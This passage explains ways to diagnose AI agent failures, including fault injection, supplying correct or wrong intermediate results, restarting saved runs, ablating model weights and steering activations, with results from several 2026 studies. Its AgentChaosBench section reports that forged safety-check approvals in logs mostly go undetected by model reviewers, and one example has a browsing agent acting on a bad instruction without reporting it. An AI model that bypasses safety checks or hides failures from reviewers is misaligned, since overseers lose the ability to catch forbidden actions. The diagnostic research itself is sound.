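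An engineer can break, replace or repair one part of an agent, restore the original, and then try another part. Each diagnosis therefore predicts what a particular change will do.

### Breaking a known part

In fault injection, a tester deliberately breaks a component and records what fails. Because the tester already knows which component is broken, the results show how well a set of tests can locate a fault.

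Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, did this with a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. Its harness has separate layers of code that, for example, match a customer's words to menu items or split a request into smaller goals. The researchers wrote a group of tests, called a slice, for each layer. The 238 tests did not call a language model, so the same code always gave the same result. They then broke seven layers, one at a time:

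| Broken layer | Change in all tests (points) | Change in its own slice (points) | Rank among 19 slices, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating requests | −4.6 | −50.0 | 1 |
| Blocking attacks | −5.0 | −63.2 | 1 |
| Rejecting unrelated requests | −1.7 | −36.4 | 1 |
| Rewriting the customer's words | −5.9 | −80.0 | 1 |
| Splitting requests into goals | −5.9 | −90.9 | 1 |
| Detecting the customer's intent | −4.2 | −25.0 | 2 |
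| Matching words to menu items | −26.5 | −95.2 | 2 |

A developer who watched only the overall score might dismiss a fall of 4.6 points as noise. The fall is small mainly because the escalation slice has only 16 of the 238 tests. Failing half of them lowers the score by 3.4 points, and three failures in one other slice account for the rest.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a broken layer unsurprisingly fails the tests written for it. The more informative result is that most of the other slices hardly changed. The matching slice was the worst hit in five of the seven cases, and in the other two, a slice that depended on the broken layer did even worse. For example, when the agent could no longer match words to menu items, it failed every test of its allergen warnings. An engineer who went by the worst-hit slice would have tried to repair the allergen check, which was working.

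The first version of the experiment was flawed because the researchers reused one running copy of the program. Orders from one round of tests were still there in the next and caused new failures, so every broken layer seemed to damage the same unrelated slices. The researchers discovered this by running the tests twice with nothing broken, a control that anyone injecting faults should include.

The faults in the table also somewhat favored the method, since the researchers chose them and most disabled a layer completely. When the researchers restored two real bugs from the program's past, no slice changed, because no test covered the affected behavior. So the method has not yet located a fault that its designers did not have in mind. It also covers only ordinary code, but the fault in model A may be inside the model.

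#### Diagnosing an injected fault from a log

Working backward from a record of a run to the fault is much harder. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present AgentChaosBench, a set of 275 recorded runs from five multi-agent systems. In 250 of the runs, they injected one of ten faults, such as a slow tool, a request sent to the wrong agent, or a safety check that approves a forbidden request. They removed all signs of the injection and asked five language models to identify the fault.

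The best of these, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It named the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. The right answer was among its top three guesses for 24 of 25 tool failures, but for only one of 25 bypassed safety checks. In a log, a forged approval looks just like a real one unless the reader knows that the agent should have refused the request.

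A fault-free recording of the same task helped with some problems. With it, Qwen3-14B recognized oversized outputs 55 percentage points more often but still could not recognize bypassed safety checks. Zhang and colleagues used general-purpose models without training or examples, so a specialized detector might do better. Still, a language model's reading of a log is weak evidence about which component failed.

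For the expense reports, the engineer can use fault injection to learn what each suspected fault looks like. Model B does better on the screen than A, so the engineer could damage B's runs in three ways and sort the resulting failures. The results might be:

| Agent | Wrong digits | Missed clicks | Duplicate reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| B with blurred receipts | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B with every click slightly displaced | 10% | 75% | 15% |
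| B without its older screenshots | 15% | 10% | 75% |
| A, unchanged | 74% | 14% | 12% |

A's failures look most like those of B with blurred receipts. A wrong digit is eight times as common with blurred receipts as with displaced clicks, so the engineer can use measured likelihoods in Bayes' rule instead of guesses. These are only estimates for A, which might react differently to the same damage.

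### Supplying a correct intermediate result

If a task has several stages, a tester can replace the result of an early stage with a correct one and let the agent do the rest. If the agent still fails, at least one problem lies in the later stages. (The two-stage puzzle study did something similar when it gave weaker models a stronger model's descriptions.)

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, applied this to planning. They took 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had marked the essential steps, turned those steps into short plans, and checked and corrected the plans by hand. An agent then tried to carry out each plan. The researchers found that carrying out the steps remained the main bottleneck even with these plans. The agent received each page as text, so misreading screenshots cannot explain the failures.

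Better overall plans alone would therefore not have made this agent reliable. But the experiment doesn't show that the agent's own planning was sound. Only 60.6% of the steps in GPT-5 nano's plans corresponded directly to steps in the human plans, and its plans averaged 5.5 steps, compared with 3.0 for the human plans. Carrying out a step such as "filter by price" also takes some planning. A language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, although the researchers checked some of these judgments by hand.

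In programming, the intermediate result can be the state of the code. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 series of related bugs, 304 in all. The agents fixed 36.5% of the bugs when they worked on code containing their own earlier fixes, and 58.9% when the researchers replaced those fixes with correct ones before each new bug. Letting the agents keep their earlier conversations raised the first figure only to 36.9%.

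The first bug in each series has no earlier fixes, so it is the same in both conditions. If the agents did equally well on those 100 bugs, the gap on the other 204 would be about 33 points instead of 22. However, Jin and colleagues kept only series in which another model could fix more than half of the bugs after correct earlier fixes. This selection favors the condition with correct fixes and may have widened the gap.

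Earlier edits can do harm by changing too much or too little. In one series, the correct fix changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those unrelated files, and all eight of its tests failed. In another series, the agent changed only the two files that the bug report named and left out three supporting changes that a later fix needed. An engineer who looked only at the later failures might have blamed the agent's understanding of those bugs.

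#### Supplying a wrong result

The reverse test shows whether a later stage uses the earlier result at all. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, studied models that can zoom in on part of an image before they answer a question about it. They replaced every enlarged region that a model requested with a random region of the same image. On questions about small details, accuracy changed as follows:

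| Model | Requested region | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% |

DeepEyes and Thyme did about as well with the wrong regions, so their accuracy on these questions evidently didn't depend on what the zoom tool returned. The other two models did depend on it, but part of their loss in accuracy came from running out of tool calls. They often detected the mismatch and called the tool again until they reached the limit, which Mini-o3 did in 84.8% of its runs. When the researchers made the models answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

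To measure the effect of a single region, Wang and colleagues calculated g, the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. The contribution of the region's content is

V = g(requested region) − g(random region).

For DeepEyes, a requested region raised g by an average of 0.412, but a random one raised it by 0.359, so the region's content contributed only 0.053. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001. A tester who compared DeepEyes only before and after it zoomed in would have greatly overestimated the zoom tool's contribution.

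### Restarting from the point of failure

A tester can also save the state of a failed run and restart it several times with different help. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, did this with 194 small programs that Qwen3-4B had written incorrectly. They offered three kinds of help: extra computation (analyzing the problem and planning a repair), information (a written specification of what the program should do), and feedback (the results of some tests). They tried all eight combinations, from no help to all three, and let the model revise the program once each time. They scored each revised program by the share of other, hidden tests it passed.

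Let q₁ᵢf be the score with planning and q₀ᵢf the score without it, where i and f are 1 if the model also has the specification and the test results, and 0 if not. The average effect of planning is

E = ¼ Σ (q₁ᵢf − q₀ᵢf),

summed over the four combinations of i and f. The same calculation for the other kinds of help gives these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Planning | Specification | Test results |
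|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.1 | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.1 | 12.9 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 8.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 0.7 |

The stronger models gained almost nothing from more planning but still benefited from the specification. An irrelevant text of the same length had no clear effect in the two models tested with it, so the content of the specification mattered.

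Testing all the combinations reveals interactions that testing each kind of help separately would miss. For Qwen3-4B, the published averages imply that test results raised the score by about 7.5 points when the model had not planned and lowered it by about 1.5 points when it had. Someone who only removed test results from the full set of help would therefore have found them useless. Planning and test results apparently fixed many of the same programs.

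Two kinds of help can also work better together than separately. On 126 failed repairs in larger programs, telling four models where to make the change had little or no effect. Telling them what the change should do added 1.3 to 4.7 points, and giving them both pieces of information added 4.8 to 10.3.

The models' requests were a poor guide to which help would benefit them most. When Lyu and colleagues let four models choose one kind of help, three asked for test results at least 95% of the time. On the small programs, those three gained less than they would have by choosing at random.

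These experiments measure which kind of help works, which doesn't establish which component failed. Another model wrote the specifications and could see the correct solutions, so the specifications could help with almost any mistake. All the small programs came from one weak model, so the results for the other models show how well they repair that model's mistakes, not what causes their own. Lyu and colleagues also allowed only one revision, and test results might be more useful to an agent that can use them repeatedly.

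#### Whether the restart is faithful

A restart is informative only if it returns the agent to the state it was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, using an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored each one five times, and continued each copy with a fixed set of rules instead of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

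The saved states omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Comparing restored copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, so a tester should also compare an unaltered copy with the original run. The final scores never differed in this experiment, but a language model might have responded to the different tool failures by acting differently.

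With a faithful restart, a tester can change one feature of the agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues on wrong claims in mathematical and logical arguments. Models openly corrected the same claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory instead of their own reasoning. An agent that repeats its own mistake may therefore be able to recognize it when it seems to come from another source.

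### Damaging and steering the model

Inside a language model, the closest counterpart to a brain injury is an ablation. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five models with about a billion parameters each and looked for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. They chose one table of weights W in one layer and replaced it with

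W′ = W ⊙ M,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. They varied s from 0.25 to 1, which removes the whole table. Another language model then checked 112,426 outputs for symptoms such as invented words or missing endings.

Damage to the attention parts and damage to the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately, each caused symptoms in somewhat more than half of the outputs, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or irrelevant text, while attention damage had relatively more effect on fluency and the form of words. The difference was reliable but small, and both kinds of damage produced most symptoms to some extent.

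The damaged models did not closely resemble people with aphasia. The researchers applied the same checks to 6,000 samples of human speech, five-sixths of them from people with aphasia:

| Symptom | Human samples | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Getting stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Roll and colleagues warn that such damage is a stress test and doesn't reveal what a part normally does. As in the earlier aphasia study, zeroed weights may be so unusual for the network that they cause symptoms of their own. Replacing the weights with their average instead gave similar results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

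The absence of symptoms is also hard to interpret. In a model with 7 billion parameters, removing a part from a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, but damaging several layers at once did cause them. Other layers may have compensated for the missing part, so an engineer cannot conclude from one harmless ablation that a part does nothing.

#### Page elements that don't exist

When engineers damage a component to diagnose a failure, the damage should reproduce the particular failure they want to explain. Aghzal and colleagues checked this in their study of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which often tried to use page elements that were not there. When they amplified the output of one feed-forward layer tenfold during valid actions, the model produced invalid ones. But these were meaningless strings such as "VA R-1000000000", whereas its natural errors were plausible requests such as "Search make,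 model, or keyword". Overloading that layer can ruin an action, but it doesn't explain why the model tries to use missing page elements.

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, worked better. Before the model wrote anything, the probe could partly predict whether the next action would be invalid. Given one invalid and one valid case, it ranked the invalid one as riskier about 80% of the time.

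The researchers then pushed the model's activity along a direction such a probe had learned. This corrected up to 85% of the invalid actions and made 7% of the valid ones invalid. At the model's usual error rate, that would mean about 277 corrections and 47 new errors in every 1,000 actions, or about 230 fewer errors overall.

But the successful repair did not show what had gone wrong. When the researchers changed the list of available actions from JSON to a numbered list, the same push lost much of its effect. If the direction simply represented that an element was missing, the format should have mattered much less. The model also didn't always depend on the list. In about half of the valid steps, it had already used the same element and could recover it from its history when the researchers scrambled the list.

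### When a repair works but the part was not broken

Some debugging methods treat a successful repair as proof of the cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces a single step of a failed run and counts that step as responsible if the run would then succeed. The method found working repairs for 42.7% of failed runs. These repairs are useful, but a better step can rescue a run even if the original step was reasonable.

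*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that several different changes could each rescue the same run. Its method edits an agent's plan or instructions and restarts the run from that point. It rescued 18% of the failures on one set of tasks and 28% on another. In one failed run, a coordinating agent told a browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Either a better instruction or a better response to the bad one might have helped. Ma and colleagues also reviewed 29 cases from a benchmark that labels one step as responsible for each failure, and they considered the label uncertain in 14.

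Repairing one component can also make up for a weakness in another. In the earlier equations for the expense reports, model B's score through commands was 0.25v + 0.75w, where v is its score for reading images (79) and w is its score for writing exact text (43). Writing is B's weaker skill, but if the engineer improved its reading from 79 to 100, its score through commands would still rise from 52 to about 57.

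An edit can also appear to fix a failed run by chance. If the run has a 20% chance of succeeding on any new attempt, an engineer who edits ten steps, one per attempt, has an 89% chance of at least one success even if none of the edits matters. Restarting the run just as often without an edit provides a fair comparison.

If repairing a component doesn't fix the failure, that doesn't necessarily mean the component was working, because the agent may have ignored the edit or a second fault may remain. Ma and colleagues could confirm or reject only 30% to 60% of their hypotheses, depending on the tasks.

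An engineer can make a stronger case by combining the methods. Damaging the suspected component in a working agent should reproduce the original kind of error, and repairing it in the failing agent should remove that error. Similar repairs to other components should help much less.

Even then, the cause may be a combination of parts. Suppose that sending the screenshots at full size raises model A's score from 46 to 75. Both the harness and model A contributed to the failures, since model B filed 70 reports correctly with the same harness and the same small screenshots. The harness removes detail that A needs and B can largely do without. Changing the harness and switching to a model that reads small print better are therefore both likely to work, and the company can choose the cheaper one.
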